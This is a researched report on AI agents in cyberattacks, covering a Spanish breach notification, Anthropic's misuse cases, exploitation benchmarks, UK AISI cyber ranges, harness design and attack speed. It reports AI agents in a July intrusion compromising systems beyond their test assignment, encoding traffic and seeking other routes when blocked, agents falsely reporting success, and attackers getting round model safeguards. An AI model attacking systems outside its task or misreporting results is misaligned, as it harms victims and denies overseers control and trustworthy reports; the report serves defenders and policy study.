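In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own, found at least one, and used it to change personal data and open invoices.

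The agency has not yet confirmed any of this. Its information comes from the affected company's notification, which it still has to analyse. It has not named the company, the attacker or the "well-known" language model. It says that a third party used the agent to link the stages of the attack, but in a Spanish verb form that marks the statement as unconfirmed.

Press reports went further than the AEPD, which says only that the agent accessed invoices, not that it copied them. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes an agent "acting on its own" that "pulled invoice data". Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, infers that an attacker was using the agent deliberately. This fits the AEPD's wording better, since it calls the agent an instrument.

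Nobody has said which model the attacker used, and some well-known models can be downloaded and run without their developer's filters or account bans. It is therefore too early to conclude that the attacker must have got past the safeguards of an advanced model, as a security executive whom Muncaster also quotes worries. Nobody has said whether a person approved any of the agent's steps either, so the case could be anything from a closely supervised operation to one where the attacker named a victim and left the agent to work alone.

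### How widely has this way of working spread?

Anthropic claims that the way of working it first saw in GTG-1002 has spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Its cases do include government spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist. The method has spread partly because anyone can now download attack harnesses that reproduce much of what the Chinese group built.

Even if some attackers in every class use agents this way, most attackers in each class may still do something simpler. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". In the much larger set of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, few had used Claude for lateral movement. Agents that run most of an intrusion were probably still unusual among people who misused Claude, at least in the period that study covered.

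Markovic reports that Google's threat researchers also see attackers automating scanning, credential theft and troubleshooting with less human involvement. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre similarly describes offensive AI as an operational capability already used in live campaigns. Neither finding shows how many attackers leave most of an intrusion to agents.

It is also uncertain how much skill the people using agents still need. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". *Offensive AI*, from the Spanish agency AEPD, more cautiously describes agents as a "significant capability multiplier" when combined with an experienced attacker's expertise. The published cases support both views to some extent. The ShinyHunters affiliates often relied on Claude to understand systems they did not, but one of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a security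 company, and the group behind GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated.

The attackers in the cyber attacks covered by Anthropic's 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The cases therefore do not show how much of an intrusion the strongest models could carry out, or how well their safeguards would work against attackers who seriously tried to use them.

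### Who did what at each stage

| Stage | Done by agents | Done by people | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Scanned for weak systems that the attacker could then pursue (GTG-2002) | Named the targets (GTG-1002, GTG-20006); set the scope for each one (GTG-50020) | Who chose the Spanish company, and why |
| Surveying it | Mapped systems and looked for flaws, often at several organisations at once (GTG-1002, GTG-10007) | Started the work and read the findings | How often people corrected the agents |
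| Getting in | Attacked flaws (GTG-1002, GTG-50020); sent phishing emails (GTG-20006); used exposed or stolen credentials (GTG-50014) | Approved the move to exploitation (GTG-1002) | How the agent in Spain was able to log in |
| Gaining privileges | Identified powerful accounts (GTG-1002); reused credentials to gain wider rights (GTG-10007) | Reviewed the stolen credentials (GTG-1002) | Whether a person approved the later steps in Spain |
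| Lateral movement | Tested credentials and moved between systems (GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-10007) | Authorised the use of credentials (GTG-1002); directed the movement (GTG-20006) | Whether the agent in Spain went beyond one application |
| Taking data | Copied and sorted data (GTG-2002, GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-50014) | Approved the final removal (GTG-1002) | Whether the invoices in Spain left the company's systems |
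| Using the data | Worked out ransoms and wrote the notes (GTG-2002) | Extorted victims and sold data (GTG-50014); published it (GTG-50029) | Whether the victims of GTG-2002 paid |

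## What can agents do in controlled tests?

In the newest tests, the strongest models have taken over a well-secured mock company network without human help, although no security team was defending it. Anthropic's published cases of crime and espionage could not have shown this, because the attackers used weaker models. Controlled tests also record how often agents fail, which investigators of real attacks can rarely work out.

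Tests of hacking ability differ mainly in how much of an attack the agent must carry out. In the least demanding tests, it must trigger a known flaw in one program. In exploitation tests, it must use such a flaw to take control of a machine, and in cyber ranges it must complete a chain of steps across a whole network.

### Triggering known flaws

CyberGym is the leading test of agents on known flaws. Its 1,507 tasks use real flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to software until something breaks. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. Scoring is automatic, and an input passes if it crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one.

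An agent that passes has usually only crashed a program. It was given a description of the flaw, so it did not have to discover it, and it did not have to gain anything from the crash. The flaws and their fixes are also public, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

By early 2026, some models were already good at writing inputs that trigger software flaws. For the harder test described in *ExploitGym* (2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write triggering inputs for the flaws that lacked them. They chose it for its strong results on CyberGym and checked its work by hand. However, the same model exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws in the finished test.

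### Exploiting a flaw

ExploitGym takes 520 of its flaws from ordinary programs and 185 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other 193 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. For each flaw, the agent starts with an input that triggers it. The agent must use the flaw to run code it has no permission to run, and bring back a piece of secret text called a flag. A second AI agent, acting as a judge, then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the flag came through a different flaw. On 58 attempts that human experts had also judged, one AI judge agreed with them every time and another agreed on 56.

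Each attempt had a two-hour limit. In results from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models each exploited 15 or fewer. The kernel flaws were the hardest. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of them and Mythos Preview 12, but no other model exploited more than one. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, so one pass through the whole test cost about $31,000.

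The researchers ran the models without their usual safety filters and switched off standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit. When they switched these defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The lower figures are a better guide to what the agents could have done to properly configured software.

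The two-hour limit lowered the score of the best model, Mythos Preview. In a separate run with six hours per task, it succeeded on 204 tasks, and its total was still rising near the end. But after the first two hours it had succeeded on only 127, which was 30 fewer than in the main test, so chance may account for much of its 37-task lead over GPT-5.5.

An agent can also score low because it gives up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. It often stopped after concluding early that a flaw was unusable. Better elicitation might have led it to keep trying.

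The two best models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on rather different tasks. Both exploited 91 of the flaws, while Mythos Preview alone exploited another 56 and GPT-5.5 alone another 26. An attacker who can use several models could therefore exploit more flaws than any single model's score suggests.

### What is the highest possible score on ExploitGym?

Those results predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that by August its models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks. Nobody knows whether the other 198 have solutions. If none does, the highest possible score would be 78%, and raw scores would understate agents' ability. An agent with a raw score of 50%, for example, would have solved 64% of the solvable tasks.

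Some of the 198 are probably impossible. Only some of the kernel flaws came with a working exploit to prove that an attack can succeed. For most of the others, the researchers knew that the flaw could make a program misbehave, but not every such flaw gives an attacker any control.

Tasks that no model has solved may still be solvable. In May, all seven models together had solved 239 of the 898 tasks, even counting the six-hour runs. Treating the rest as impossible would have put the highest possible score at 27%, but within months OpenAI's models had solved almost three times as many tasks.

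The two counts are not fully comparable because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent found its answer. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in May, but Wang and colleagues rejected 90 of them because the agent had used a different flaw from the one they gave it. Some of OpenAI's 700 solved tasks may also have been solved this way, so the highest possible score under the stricter rules could be below 78%.

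Raw scores can also overstate ability when an agent gets the answer without solving the task. Unlike capturing a flag through a different flaw, this doesn't show that the agent can hack. The July intrusion shows that the risk is real, since it began when agents working on ExploitGym looked for what Axios called "unintended ways to access information" they needed for the test.

### Completing a whole chain

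The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges to test whether agents can complete attacks with many steps. Its range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and 100 million of them cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

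Long chains are hard because small risks of failure add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry would complete all 32 steps in 19% of its runs (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would complete them in 72%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain how a slightly more reliable model can do much better on a range.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI has since built harder ranges.

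| Range | What it simulates | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Doing Life | A small company network with basic defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10, Claude Mythos 5 2 of 10 (December 2026) |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger defences | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none (December 2026) |

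The May results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI tested in April. AISI noted that such updates can noticeably change a model's ability even when its name stays the same.

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

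Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had planted for agents to find. Zero Energy had no such path, as AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the agents found routes that its designers had not intended. The agents also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its ranges before. This makes solving Zero Energy much stronger evidence of hacking ability than solving The Last Ones.

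However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave the agents a head start, so they did not face quite the network AISI meant to build. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results from the released versions.

### How quickly have results risen?

When AISI reported its April tests, it said that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in every run about seven months after a model first completed The Last Ones.

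The AI security company Irregular also found large gains when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. It tested them on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the most difficult group. The labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

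Researchers also track progress by the length of task that agents can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study from spring 2026, found that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released that February, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts just over three hours. Among models released since 2024, the task length agents could handle at that success rate had doubled every 5.7 months. Growth was faster in software engineering, with a doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to METR's figures in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

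If the trend for hacking tasks had continued, the best models of December 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks of about 11 hours. But such estimates depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry each task it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens, the estimated length of the tasks it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The trend would take ten months to produce a rise that large. Part of the rise may come from the second try rather than the larger budget, since retrying only the failed tasks can raise a score but never lower it.

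Performance on AISI's ranges also depends on budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. According to Help Net Security, AISI has also said that without its token limit, success rates on its shorter tasks would be too high for reliable time estimates.

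The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the tasks agents can complete are clearly getting longer. By May, Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in more than half of its runs. Twenty hours is already longer than the trend predicts for December, although the budget for the range was far larger.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

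Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the top open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's short tasks. On the ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the ranges because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled with long plans. NIST, the American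 standards agency, found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller than its July estimate. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Kimi's weights became public in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap "has broadly held".

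A gap of about half a year means that people whom closed developers would try to block can get similar abilities some months later. The safeguards on closed models can work well. When Wang and colleagues turned GPT-5.5's default filters back on, the filters stopped 88% of ExploitGym attempts before the agent used any tools, and none of the other attempts came close to an exploit. However, the researchers did not try to disguise their requests, as a determined attacker would. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

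The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how people use the copies they run themselves. Z.ai has acknowledged this about GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Users can often undo a model's refusal training, though they may not need to. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

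In a controlled test, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An attacker with a downloaded model could therefore build a working exploit from a published fix before most people have installed it.

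Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion with GLM-5.2 after the leading American models declined to help, Axios reports.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 has completed AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap stays at six to seven months, a model that anyone can download could solve Zero Energy by about April 2027. This projection is based on a short trend, and AISI said in July that the gap might change. An attacker would also need a harness and somewhere to run the model.

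### How do test networks differ from defended ones?

The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, had no defensive software and nobody watching the network, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's newer ranges are more realistic. In one of them, Doing Life, every machine runs real-time antivirus software and the network blocks weaker login methods, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

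These basic defences seem to help. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Mythos Preview, an older model, had completed The Last Ones in six of ten. The two networks differ in other ways, though, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

A security team could make a larger difference than software alone. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Defenders who noticed the attack in that time could have disconnected machines or replaced stolen passwords. Hugging Face's staff locked out the July intruders about two days after the agents first ran code on a production server. Defenders would have less time against GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours. It could start when the staff go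 home and finish around the time they return.

Real companies can also be easier targets than a range. They have employees an attacker can trick, old machines that nobody maintains and passwords left in public files. AISI's December tests had no connection to the internet, so agents could not have used leaked passwords as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The same success rate is also more useful to some attackers than to others. A criminal who wants money can attack many companies and doesn't need to get into any particular one. If an agent had a 20% chance of getting into each of ten similar companies, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting into at least one. A spy who needs one particular network has a harder task, because every failed attempt may alert its defenders.

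## What does the harness contribute, and what does the model?

A good harness can help a model complete a long attack that it would otherwise fail, but this help matters less as models improve. On short hacking tasks, using a newer model now tends to improve results more than using a specialised harness. The harness also affects what an agent tends to do, and OpenAI's early experiments suggest that this effect can be more than a hundredfold.

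### The parts of a security-research harness

Most security-research harnesses have an action loop, standard tools, stored notes, a coordinator and a step that checks results. Each part makes up for a weakness of the model on its own.

A model cannot act without the loop, which also lets it recover from mistakes. The tools are mostly programs that human security specialists already use. A model could write its own program to list the machines on a network, but an established scanner is faster and more reliable.

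Agents need notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of a few scans can use up much of that. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found that old output piled up in the tested agents as an attack went on, which made long attacks harder. A harness can save the important facts, clear the rest and let the model continue from a short summary.

The coordinator is usually a model too. It keeps track of the overall plan and gives smaller jobs to other agents, which can work in parallel. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) found that agents in simpler harnesses lost sight of the larger goal and did only surface-level work. The study's own harness, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight agents at once and sent one to investigate whenever a scan turned up something interesting. A person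 can't follow several leads at once like this, and one of the professionals in the study noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

The harness checks results because models often report success when they have failed. A separate agent or program repeats the step and rejects any finding it can't reproduce. ARTEMIS has such a check, but it still reported that it had used a default password to log in to a system, when the system had only sent it back to the login page.

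### Why the same design serves attack and defence

Much of this design came from people who wanted to find flaws before attackers did. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems that searched millions of lines of code for flaws to patch, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that the seven competing teams found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing in August 2025. Google developed its Big Sleep agent for a similar purpose. The security company XBOW submitted over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months through HackerOne, which passes such reports to the companies affected, and reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard in June 2025.

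A defender often has to carry out most of an attack to find out whether a weakness is real. Companies hire penetration testers to do this. The testers survey the network, get in and see how far they can go, as a criminal would. Unlike criminals, they have permission and report what they find, but they can use the same software.

The models are also general-purpose. Anthropic describes Claude's ability to find and exploit flaws as a by-product of developing generally useful assistants. A model that is good at reading code, running programs and working out why something failed will be good at much of hacking, whoever is using it.

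Both research teams published their harnesses. Singer and colleagues argue that dual-use security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. Lin and colleagues add that such harnesses are easy to build, so publishing one more adds little risk. The historical argument is weaker, because many older tools were of little use to people without the skill to operate them. A harness that supplies some of that skill may help attackers who lack it.

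### The harness behind GTG-1002

The Chinese group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign built its harness largely from parts anyone could get. It started with Claude Code, a general harness for programming, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The connections used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software, and let Claude run commands, use a web browser, analyse code and test whether an attack had worked.

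Claude also coordinated each attack by breaking it into small technical jobs and passing them to sub-agents. The software around it tracked each attack's progress, combined results from different sessions and moved the work from one stage to the next. People approved the most important steps.

Anthropic concluded that the attackers' own development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". The weakest part of the harness seems to have been its check on results, since the attackers had to validate Claude's claims carefully. Anthropic's account cannot show how much the harness contributed to the campaign, because nobody has run the same attacks with the same model in a simpler harness.

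Other attackers no longer have to do this integration themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that public frameworks such as PentAGI "reproduce much of the same scaffolding" for anyone who downloads them. PentAGI is an open-source project meant for penetration testers. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes a coordinating agent that receives a goal and directs one agent to gather information, another to plan the attack and a third to run the commands.

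Some attackers have already used public software of this kind. The extortionist in GTG-50020 attacked victims' websites with an open-source testing platform. The students and their colleagues in GTG-10007 had a more elaborate setup, in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. The harness saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last one had stopped.

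Attackers can get a harness for free, but they still need access to a capable model. Several of the groups Anthropic investigated stole that access. The French-speaking hacktivist in GTG-50029, for instance, ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys to AI services.

### What happens when only the harness changes?

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) calls the harness "the decisive engineering surface" in automated penetration testing. Testing this claim requires changing the harness while keeping the model the same.

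Incalmo, a harness from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, produced the most striking result. Singer and colleagues built 40 mock networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at each. An attack succeeded if the agent reached at least one important machine or set of data. The model succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo, but on only 3 with a simple harness in which it wrote its own commands with the help of expert instructions.

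Anthropic compares Incalmo to a translator. The model chooses a broad task, such as moving to another machine, and conventional programs turn it into specific commands. This division of labour mattered more than the choice of model. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine of them. When the models had to choose among 19 smaller ready-made actions instead of the broad tasks, none succeeded on any network. Removing the services that tracked the network and possible routes through it reduced each model's successes by only one to five networks.

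The programs inside Incalmo also supplied much of the hacking skill. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 plan and carry out all the tasks itself, it failed on all three networks they tried. The result of 37 to 3 therefore shows how well a model can plan an attack when specialists have automated the steps. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model could carry out those steps itself. The networks also had only known flaws and no defenders.

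Incalmo did much worse on a real network. Lin and colleagues tested several harnesses on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Incalmo stalled while surveying the network and found nothing, which the researchers blamed on its rigid task plan. A harness that supplies ready-made skills can fail badly on a network those skills don't suit.

ARTEMIS leaves more of the decisions to the models. Its coordinator can create whatever sub-agents it needs and write instructions for each. Lin and colleagues scored each participant by adding up the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws found. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in a simple research harness called CyAgent, 38.6 in OpenAI's programming harness Codex and 53.2 in ARTEMIS. Its ARTEMIS score was higher than those of five of the ten professionals.

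Persistence was probably part of the reason. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS kept going for the whole ten hours that counted. On Cybench, a set of shorter hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. They think that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and organise its work but doesn't add to its knowledge of security.

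Changing the models mattered at least as much as changing the harness. A second version of ARTEMIS, with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 95.2, which was 42 points more than ARTEMIS with GPT-5 alone, and beat nine of the ten professionals. In CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only about four points more than GPT-5. A poor harness may hide differences between models because none gets far enough for its ability to matter. With so few runs, chance could explain much of these differences.

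The study also found that the harness affected whether a model refused the task. Claude Code and another harness, MAPTA, produced no findings because their models refused, while ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals. Zero findings in such a comparison may therefore reflect a refusal rather than a lack of skill.

### Do newer models need less help?

Anthropic compared an older and a newer model on a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. With only ordinary tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, never found the targets and gave up. With Incalmo, it took data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw without Incalmo, wrote a working attack and took data from at least two of the databases.

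Sonnet 4.5 managed this in only two of five attempts, however, and without Incalmo it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tried. Anthropic still concluded that barriers to using AI in this way were "rapidly coming down", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. Later models have gone further, and the GPT-6 models that completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range built and repaired some of their own tools.

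Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary made a more systematic comparison in *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026). They used 104 practice websites published by XBOW, each containing a secret that an agent could reach only by breaking in. They ran three general programming harnesses, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and compared the results with published scores for two specialised security harnesses. In the table, the scores in each column show the effect of changing the harness, and those in the Codex row show the effect of changing the model.

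| Harness | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi (general) | 50.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenCode (general) | 53.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Codex (general) | 67.3% | 79.8% | 92.3% |
| MAPTA (security) | 76.9% | No score given | No score given |
| PentestGPT V2 (security) | No score given | 85.0% | No score given |

Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points with no change of harness. The security harnesses beat Codex by 9.6 points with GPT-5 and by 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. But when Codex had two runs, it broke into 77.9% of the websites at least once with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more than the security harnesses had.

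The choice of harness still mattered. Codex scored 17 points higher than Pi with the same model, a larger difference than any specialised harness made. OpenCode and Pi tended to stop earlier when an attempt was going badly, much as the simpler harnesses did on the university network. OpenAI designed Codex around its own models, so the gap might be smaller with models from other companies.

Dhakal and colleagues also tried two sets of extra instructions about security testing with Codex. Both lowered its average score and raised its costs, so a specialized harness needs more than expert advice in the prompt to outperform a general one.

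This is good evidence that better models can make up for a simpler harness, but it has weaknesses. The researchers didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves, so those systems may have had different budgets and conditions. They also gave the newer model a higher spending limit, $5 per website for GPT-5.5 compared with $0.75 for GPT-5. The higher limit probably explains little of the gain, since GPT-5.5 broke into 89 of the websites for $0.75 or less, more than GPT-5's total of 81 across two runs. A bigger concern is that the websites are public, so the newer models may have learned about them in training.

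Each website is also a separate, fairly small problem. An agent working on one has little use for a coordinator or a long memory, the parts of a harness that should matter most in an attack on a whole network. So the small gains from MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 don't show that a harness would add as little to a longer attack.

Research on ordinary programming suggests the same thing. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a standard test by 9.6 points over a minimal harness. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the gain was 4.1 points. Complex harnesses generally added less as models improved, though the decline wasn't smooth in every model family. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that none of three alternative harnesses gave any of four models a higher first-attempt success rate than a minimal harness did.

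In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness played an even smaller role, accounting for 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a programming task, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself. The experiment covered only three models, and the model's share might have been larger if their abilities had varied more. The harness had more effect on cost. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. That could matter to an attacker who pays per token or has a limited supply of stolen access, even if the success rate stays the same.

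The claim that the harness is decisive is therefore most convincing for older models on long attacks. It looks wrong for recent models on short tasks, provided that they have a competent general harness. The main uncertainty is about long attacks by the strongest recent models, because none of these studies compared several harnesses on a large network with a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. They therefore don't show whether the large gains seen with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 persist in models that strong.

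### How the harness affects what agents are inclined to do

A harness can also restrain an agent. Every action has to pass through the harness, which can record or block it, and the harness can keep its records on a separate machine where the agent cannot alter them. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a simple harness for penetration testing, argues that work on elaborate harnesses may bring only temporary benefits if models learn to organise long tasks themselves. Harnesses would still be needed to record or block those models' actions.

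After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested how much its harness affected its models' behaviour. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. The agents in the July attack had run with short, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) could cut the rate of such attacks to less than one percent of the rate under the short instructions.

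This result concerns the model's propensity to attack, not its capability. The same model could still carry out the attack if someone ran it with other instructions. An attacker who writes his own harness can leave out OpenAI's prompt, so the finding is more reassuring about accidents among ordinary customers than about deliberate misuse.

It is also unclear what caused the drop, because OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which may have been enough by itself, or the harness may have given the agents fewer opportunities. OpenAI reported the result only as a ratio, so readers cannot tell how common the attacks were before the change. If they occurred in one run out of ten, a hundredfold drop would leave one in a thousand. A company that runs very large numbers of agents could still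 see many attacks at that rate, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

OpenAI's report names two different harnesses for this result. The introduction to its alignment section attributes a drop of "over 100x" to the "production ChatGPT harness", but later in the section the report credits the "production Codex harness". These could be two experiments or two descriptions of one. Codex is built for programming and can run commands on a computer, so it is closer to the set-up in the July attack than an ordinary chat is. If the result came only from ChatGPT, it would be weaker evidence about how OpenAI's programming agents behave.

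OpenAI also tested a Codex feature called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before they go ahead. It can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the July attack and reported that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Unlike the system prompt, this check doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But a test on past records can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. They might have looked for another way to do the same thing, as many did when they ran into other obstacles that month.

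## How fast, how large and how cheap are these attacks?

Agents took about three hours in one case, and under thirteen in another, to get from a first foothold to control of a victim's systems. One criminal used agents to attack about 1,200 websites in three weeks, at an average cost of about $50 per break-in. Reports often conflate four measures: how many actions the agents take per minute, how long they take to get from entry to control, how many targets they attack at once, and how much each success costs. An attack can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, the agents at Hugging Face took only a few recorded actions per minute but gained control across several groups of servers within half a day.

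### Actions per minute

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the July intrusion, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the timeline by the technology company noze. The first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, 107.8 hours later. That is an average of 163 actions an hour, or 2.7 a minute.

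The agents' pace varied. Hugging Face recovered 1,135 actions from 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking for a way in, an average of less than one a minute. It recovered 7,677 from 11 July, the day they broke through, an average of 5.3 a minute. A skilled person could type commands that quickly for a while, but not for 24 hours, and would also need time to read the results.

The true rate was probably higher, because the recovered log is incomplete. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered. The rate also depends on what counts as one action. Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, and counting each cluster once would lower the average to about one a minute.

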